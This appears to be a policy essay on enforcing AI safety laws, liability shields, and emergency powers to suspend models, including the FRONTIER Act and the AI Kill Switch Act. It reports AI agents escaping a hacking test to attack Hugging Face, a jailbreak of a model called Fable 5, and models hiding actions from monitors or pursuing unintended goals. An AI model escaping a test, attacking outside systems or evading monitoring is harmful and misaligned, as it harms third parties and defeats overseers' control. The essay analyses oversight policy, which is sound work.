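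The law has changed what companies do. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case about tagging faces in photographs. A judge approved the settlement in February 2021, and in November the company announced that it would switch off face recognition and delete more than a billion people's face templates. Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the internet, agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States. Public criticism and regulators also influenced these decisions. The law also led companies to withhold harmless products. Sony, for example, didn't sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the dog recognizes its owners' faces.

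Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but let only its attorney general enforce it, and that office did not sue under it until 2022. The first defendant was Meta, Facebook's parent company, which settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois figure. An official can therefore win a larger settlement than private lawyers, but Texans waited 13 years for the first suit.

Damages in Illinois became very large because the statute didn't specify what counts as one violation. In 2023 the state's supreme court held, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, that each scan of a worker's finger is a separate violation. At $1,000 a scan, an employee who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 days could claim $1 million. White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers. The judges noted that trial courts could award less, and invited the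 legislature to reconsider. In another case, a jury found that the railway company BNSF had taken truck drivers' fingerprints 45,600 times without proper consent, and a judge awarded $5,000 for each time, a total of $228 million. BNSF later settled for $75 million.

In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that a person can recover only once when the same company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. Under that rule, damages for White Castle's 9,500 workers would total $9.5 million at the lower rate, less than a thousandth of the company's estimate. The amendment greatly reduced the potential damages while keeping the private right to sue, which suggests that the law's drafting caused more of the problem than private enforcement itself did.

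### Who can sue under the AI laws

State legislators seem to have taken a harsher lesson from this history, and their frontier model laws leave enforcement to officials, mainly the attorney general.

| Measure | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | None for violations |
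| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Whistleblowers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Whistleblowers only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Attorney general; a state agency for missing or false disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for disclosure statements | None created; existing rights kept |
| Center for AI Policy model bill | New federal agency | Strict liability, with possible punitive damages | Allowed |

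California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains that whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but can win only court orders and legal fees. Outsiders would struggle to build a case even if they could sue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymized annual summary.

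New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the public no right to sue, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that whistleblowers can still sue over retaliation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators sharply reduced the act's penalties, which were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

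Illinois is the most surprising case, given its experience with private lawsuits over fingerprints. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted version of SB 315, reserves its largest penalties for suits brought "exclusively by the Attorney General". A state agency can also hold a hearing and charge a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The act disclaims any private right of action but preserves remedies under other laws, so an injured person can still sue for negligence. *SB3180* (2026), a separate bill on the use of people's data to train AI, would let users sue, though it had got no further than a Senate panel in February.

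At the other extreme, the model bill would make developers strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful, with an exception for honest errors. They could not defend themselves by showing that the model was open-source or that nobody could have foreseen its behaviour. thezvi supports civil liability in principle but suspects that this version goes too far.

None of the four state measures lets a member of the public sue an official for failing to act. A state attorney general who dislikes the law or favors the developer can leave it unenforced, as successive attorneys general did in Texas. The maximum fines are also small for companies with billions in revenue, so a developer that expects one $1 million penalty may reasonably accept it as a business expense. Injury suits are the main remaining private check, and California has made them slightly easier.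 EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes a law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Ball's liability shield

Dean Ball's 2025 plan would offer certified developers immunity from injury suits, but only for other people's misuse of their models. Victims could still sue if a model escaped during internal testing and defrauded people, and developers would still have to obey other laws, such as civil rights laws.

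Ball points out that fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company the criminal used, and he thinks AI will become as basic a service as the telephone. He also expects lawyers to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, ran partly on an Anthropic model, so anyone Manus harmed would probably sue Anthropic, however little Anthropic had contributed to the harm. He notes that only about half of the money defendants pay in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. And the first binding safety standards would come from judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI.

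His figures on costs are a good argument for a compensation fund, but the comparison with telephones is weaker. A telephone company carries speech that it doesn't write and mostly may not listen to, whereas an AI developer trains the system that answers the criminal and can design it to refuse. Ball replies that intelligence underlies everything people do, so almost any harm would be foreseeable. That would be a strong objection to holding developers liable for all misuse, but a court applying ordinary negligence law would ask only whether the developer took reasonable care.

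Ball suggests that legislators might limit the immunity to incidents with less than $500 million in damage. Above that figure, the developer could lose immunity or keep only a presumption that it had been careful, which victims could try to rebut. Oddly, victims of a $400 million attack might then get nothing from the developer, while victims of a $600 million attack could sue. A government worried mainly about catastrophes may accept that, but the victims of the smaller attack lose the right to sue because of a certificate they had no part in choosing. One safeguard for them is that if the government revokes an auditor's licence, every developer that auditor certified loses immunity, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax auditors.

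Ball's later draft bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), is more favorable to lawsuits. It would have Congress declare injury law better suited to AI than "static regulations or licensure". Courts would consider who had practical and legal control over the system when the harm happened, but no one would get immunity. The two texts are consistent if Ball objects only to suits over customers' misuse, though their emphasis differs considerably.

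California's auditing bill, SB 813, originally included a legal defence for certified developers, but legislators dropped it before the bill became law on 9 September 2026. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his plan, as the bill's source. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm. A developer can therefore show the jury a good audit, but the victim can still argue that the auditor missed something. This seems fairer than immunity, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, which the law does not require.

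### Catastrophes, secrets and conflicting rulings

Injury suits can do little to prevent or compensate for the worst harms. Suppose a company worth $300 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $3 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $300 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the cost to the public but would lose money for shareholders. Damages also cannot compensate people who have died. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for risks before a catastrophe happens. That would help if small accidents usually come before large ones, but a jury would have to guess the size of a disaster that never occurred.

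People can bring an injury suit only after the harm is done, for example after a hospital's computers have failed, which is a reason to have some control before release. But they can sue over skipped tests or missed deadlines before anyone is hurt, and a court could then order the agency to test the model.

Any suit that examines how a model works risks exposing secrets. Each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other, and a developer's safety tests may show criminals how to get around its safeguards. Judges can order that only the lawyers and experts see such documents, and Ball's draft would require such an order before a court disclosed secrets that developers had submitted to the government. These orders mostly work for trade secrets, though each additional expert is another person who might leak them. Suits against an agency for failing to act require much less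 disclosure. To decide whether officials tested a model by the deadline, a judge needs only the date of the test and perhaps a redacted certificate.

Courts could also set conflicting standards. A jury in Texas might find a developer careless for leaving out a filter that an Illinois jury considered unnecessary. Since most developers sell the same model everywhere, they would have to satisfy the strictest jury or stop selling in that state. Carmakers have faced this problem for decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so the first appeal about a model might finish after two newer ones are on sale. Congress could reduce the conflict by letting juries treat compliance with a published federal standard as strong evidence of care.

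Congress could avoid conflicting rulings in suits against the agency by sending them all to the D.C. Circuit, as it already does with challenges to national air pollution rules. But a court can usually order officials only to make a decision, without telling them what to decide. An official who wanted to be lenient could comply by running a poor test and quickly approving the model. Outsiders would then have to show that the approval was unreasonable, which would be hard without seeing the test.

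## Emergencies and the general case for discretion

Defenders of official discretion think that a government in a real emergency won't have time for hearings, appeals and lawsuits, and that laws written beforehand won't fit the emergency.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues mostly for limiting rulers, but Locke still wanted the executive to have a power he called prerogative. It lets a ruler act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". To stop a fire spreading down a street, for example, somebody may have to pull down an innocent man's house, even if property law forbids it. Locke pointed out that legislatures are not always sitting, are too large to move quickly, and cannot foresee everything.

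In the 1920s Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi party, argued that the sovereign must be free to decide both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. His reason, as quoted in Criddle's *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (2010), was that "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated". Schmitt went much further than Locke, who tied prerogative to the public good and let the people judge how rulers used it.

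The case for discretion over AI models can be made without appealing to a sovereign. The argument begins with the claim that nobody can list in advance every danger a new model might create. Some of the harm would be irreversible, so even a short delay could be disastrous, and only the executive has the secret intelligence and the speed to act in time. Voters, the press and rival politicians can punish a president who abuses the power. If all of this is true, Congress should give the executive broad power over models and not interfere, because detailed limits would either hinder the executive or have no effect.

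### Dangers that nobody listed

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). METR, the testing group, reported in August that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

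In June, officials had worried about customers misusing Fable 5, a model on sale. In the July incident at Hugging Face, the models acted on their own, and at least one of them was not on sale. A law written in June to deal with customer misuse would not have covered that incident.

The incident is good evidence that officials will meet dangers they did not plan for, but weaker evidence that they need an unlimited power. Dario Amodei's list of four grounds for blocking a model, published before the incident, included loss of control. Legislators can name a harm without predicting how it will come about, just as a law against murder need not list the weapons. Since the attack came from an internal test, a power to stop releases would not have prevented it, however much discretion officials had.

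### Speed and secret knowledge

Waiting for a court plainly allows irreversible harm in some cases. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, a ruling next month won't help the patients. But a mistaken order can also do permanent harm, for instance if it stops a hospital's security staff from using the model to find flaws in its systems. The risk of delay is a reason to act before anyone has proved the danger, but not to leave the order in place after there has been time to check.

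The executive knows things that others don't, such as what foreign spies are trying to steal. In the two main cases of 2026, however, the crucial information came from companies. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable's safeguards, and Hugging Face announced the attack on its own systems. Officials may have known more than they revealed. But a government that depends on companies for warnings has a reason to tell them how it will use what they report, because a developer that fears an indefinite shutdown may not report a flaw.

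The best-supported claim for discretion is that it is fast. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to stop Fable. By contrast, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that two months after the Hugging Face attack, the House had one week left before a break lasting until after the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. At the start of an emergency, someone in the executive branch will have to act alone.

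### Whether politics is check enough

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that Congress and the courts can no longer do much to restrain a president by law. They think politics restrains him instead, because he needs public support and people who distrust him will not give it. A sensible president will therefore constrain himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or by publishing information that lets outsiders check what he does.

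The events of 2026 give this theory some support. Commerce lifted the Fable controls after 18 days, without a court order, and members of Congress had been asking questions. But Anthropic had also made concessions, so it is hard to tell how much the political pressure mattered.

But the administration mostly did the opposite of what Posner and Vermeule would expect from a president who wants to be trusted. It kept the testing framework secret and told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Voters cannot punish a decision they never hear about, and few would change their vote because one company lost three weeks of sales. Trump also cannot run for a third term. Politics is probably a poor check on an official who quietly holds back a single model, though a decent one on a president who shuts down every model in the country.

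### Black holes and grey holes

Vermeule also argues that legal limits on emergency power are bound to fail. *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (Vermeule, 2009) describes two kinds of gap in American law. In a "black hole", the law openly exempts the executive from legal constraints. In a "grey hole", a constraint exists on paper but does little in practice. Criddle's examples are "reasonableness" and "good cause", standards that courts can apply more loosely in a crisis. Vermeule considers it utopian to hope for a legal system without such holes.

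This describes June 2026 fairly accurately. Congress exempted export controls from most ordinary court review, which makes them close to a black hole. The export rule's phrase "unacceptable risk" could easily become a grey hole if a judge reviewed it and deferred to whatever officials said.

The holes may not be inevitable. A writer at Law & Liberty informally reviewed the "good cause" exception, which lets agencies skip public comment on new rules, and found a pattern that did not fit the picture of an emergency state. GAO reported in December 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Agencies use the exception too often for it to be mainly about emergencies. That is not reassuring, but Congress could narrow such an exception without leaving the country defenceless.

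The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus uses the same two terms in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) to argue against accepting such gaps. He thinks grey holes are worse than black ones, because the government can claim a court approved its actions when the court hardly examined them. He wants legislators, officials and judges to design procedures that suit secret or urgent cases, such as Britain's special advocates. These procedures have serious faults, but they show that a government can keep a secret and still let someone argue against its case. Vermeule may be right that some holes will always remain, but it doesn't follow that the power to block AI models has to be one of them.

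### Acting first and answering afterwards

Oren Gross, another law professor, argues in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that an official facing an extreme danger may break the law if he admits it openly, and that the public or its representatives should then decide whether to approve what he did or hold him responsible. President Lincoln did something similar in 1861 when he suspended prisoners' right to go before a judge and then told Congress what he had done. Congress passed a statute on the subject in 1863.

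Gross wants to avoid stretching ordinary law to fit a crisis, because officials can use the stretched reading again afterwards. Under his model, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have announced that no statute clearly allowed him to stop Fable, that he was ordering it anyway, and that Congress should judge him. Lutnick's letter instead claimed ordinary authority under the export rules, and a later secretary can make the same claim. However, Gross's proposal depends heavily on officials admitting that they are acting illegally. Frightened legislators also tend to approve what officials have already done, and a developer that receives an openly unlawful order has to guess whether Congress will soon make it lawful.

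Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes making emergency powers legal but increasingly hard to keep. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for about two months. The next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. South Africa's constitution has a similar scheme with fewer steps. An emergency lasts 21 days at first, the legislature can extend it once by simple majority, and any further extension needs 60%.

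In the 435-member House, Ackerman's thresholds are 218, 261, 305 and 348 votes. A party with 259 seats could grant the first extension alone, but it would need two votes from the other side for the second and 89 for one that requires 80%. A president who had used the power mainly against his enemies would be unlikely to get those votes.

Under Ackerman's plan, a determined fifth of the House could end an order that was still justified. Ackerman can reply that after six months Congress has had time to pass an ordinary law. His plan was meant for mass detention after terrorist attacks and would be too cumbersome for a dispute about one model, which a judge could handle better. It would suit a broader emergency power, such as requiring every developer to wait for permission until officials had dealt with a wave of attacks.

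### The record of the National Emergencies Act

American experience suggests that emergency powers can outlast the emergency, though some of their defenders expect otherwise. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four old national emergencies still in effect, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, the Act requires public notice of a declaration, makes it expire after a year by default, and lets Congress overturn it.

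But a president can renew a declaration just by publishing a notice. Ending one against his will became much harder in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by a vote that never goes to the president. Congress now has to pass a resolution that he can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both chambers. It voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

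The notices in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) show what happened to the 89 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and July 2025.

| Position in late June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in force | 45 |
| A president ended it | 32 |
| Lapsed because nobody renewed it | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Unclear | 6 |

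Of the 45 emergencies still in force, 24 were more than ten years old. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Fortune (2019) reported 31 in effect in January 2019, so the total had risen by nearly half in seven and a half years. Congress ended only the Covid emergency, in April 2023.

Even the five lapses are less significant than they look. When the emergency over Russian uranium lapsed, the president had already declared a new one that protected the same property. Another emergency, over Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because Trump renewed it late.

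These figures don't show that most of the declarations are abuses. Nearly all of them support economic sanctions, because the main sanctions law requires a declared emergency, and Congress would probably vote by a large margin to keep those against North Korea. Presidents also ended 32 emergencies themselves, although they replaced some of these with newer declarations on the same subject. The narrower lesson for AI is that an expiry date does little to limit a power if the person who wants it can renew it alone. Presidents can also use old declarations for new purposes. In his 2023 AI order, for example, Biden amended an emergency about foreign hackers that Obama had declared in 2015.

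### Two bills that would let officials stop a model

The power to suspend for an "imminent catastrophic risk" in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has a better kind of expiry date. The Commerce Secretary can renew a final order without anyone else's approval, but only by making a new finding, which a court can review. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary also can't get around the 45-day limit on a provisional order by issuing another one, unless the facts are materially different.

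Several other provisions are sensible. The Secretary can restrict only part of a model's use, such as one feature or one group of customers. He has to lift the order once the developer meets its conditions, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a private verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell him within 72 hours, which would give him some of the knowledge he lacks. But he doesn't have to publish provisional orders, only final ones, so the public might have to learn about the first 45 days of a restriction from the developer.

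Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic.

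The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) does not quite fit either the Fable case or the Hugging Face attack. The Secretary can give an order only after a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. In the Fable case, officials had a report of a jailbreak but no known incident of this kind. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it doesn't count, though the government's lawyers would answer that the test ended when the agents got out. Supporters describe the bill as a power to act on a credible risk, but that phrase appears only in the provisions on what companies must be able to do.

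Once something has happened, however, the bill is very broad. An incident can be ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour, or a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system without harming anyone. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Today's agents sometimes do that in small ways, for instance by deleting a file the user wanted to keep.

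The order must be proportionate to the incident, but it has no expiry date. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if he doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can then go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. A court could therefore hear the case in the first week, which is a real advantage over the FRONTIER Act. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. Unlike the June letter, the bill requires the company to preserve evidence and warn users where it can, and it requires officials writing the rules to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

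The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would forbid officials to use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law mentions section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention it, so Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a small incident, but perhaps not to prevent a catastrophe it expected.

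The Center for American Progress, which condemned the administration's actions as de facto licensing, calls both bills early attempts at solving the problem. It would accept a temporary power to restrict a model, including an open-weight one, as long as officials have to disclose when they use the power and developers can go to court. It also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. The record of the National Emergencies Act is a reason to be careful about relying on an override, since a president could veto it. A safer rule would end a long restriction unless Congress votes to keep it.

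### A flaw discovered on a Friday evening

Suppose that at six o'clock on a Friday evening a security researcher shows the Commerce Department that a model already on sale will help almost anyone attack water treatment plants. The developer says it can fix the flaw in ten days but thinks the danger exaggerated, and it refuses to switch the model off. (If it agreed, nobody would need an order.)

With invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance each day that somebody uses the flaw to do $5 billion in damage. The expected harm is then

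0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million a day.

If switching the model off costs $10 million a day, the official should do it immediately. Waiting two and a half days for a judge on Monday morning would save $25 million but add $250 million in expected harm. If the fix then works and cuts the daily chance of harm to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to $5 million a day, and keeping the model off costs twice as much as it saves.

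An official with unlimited discretion could send the shutdown order at seven o'clock, and the model might be off before nine. A conscientious official would call the engineers on Saturday, have the fix tested when it was ready, and lift the order in about ten days. But nothing would require an official to do this, and he could instead leave the model off until the developer offered him something or a rival had launched its own model.

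Under section 8, the official could send the order at about the same time. He would need a preliminary determination that the risk was imminent and catastrophic, a basis for the order, the conditions for lifting it, and a written reason for giving no notice. That might take an extra hour if the department had already prepared a form. The two approaches differ considerably after the order is sent.

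| Time after the order | Unlimited discretion | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Nothing required | Developer gets a chance to fix the flaw |
| Day 3 | Nothing required | Four congressional committees have the order and its basis |
| Day 10 | Nothing required | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| Day 24 | Nothing required | Answer due, if the developer reported the fix and applied on day 10 to have the order lifted |
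| Day 40 | Nothing required | Latest date for a decision after the hearing |
| Day 45 | Nothing required | Order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| Day 135 | Nothing required | Latest date on which the final order lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

Homeland Security could not act under the AI Kill Switch Act that evening, because nobody had yet attacked a water plant. It would have to wait for the kind of incident it wants to prevent.

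Section 8 therefore gives up almost no speed, but it corrects mistakes too slowly. If the developer fixed the flaw in ten days and the Secretary took the full 14 to answer, the two extra weeks would cost $140 million and prevent only $70 million in expected harm. No court could review the provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The official acted alone because he couldn't wait until Monday, but that urgency hardly justifies delaying court review for six weeks. An order that lapsed after seven days unless a judge extended it would avoid this delay.

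The case is harder if nobody can fix the flaw, because the danger would still be real on day 135, and a judge who reviewed the evidence would probably agree. But the Secretary could no longer claim that Congress had lacked time to act. He could ask Congress to vote on keeping the model off the market, and if he could not persuade a majority by then, the order should end.
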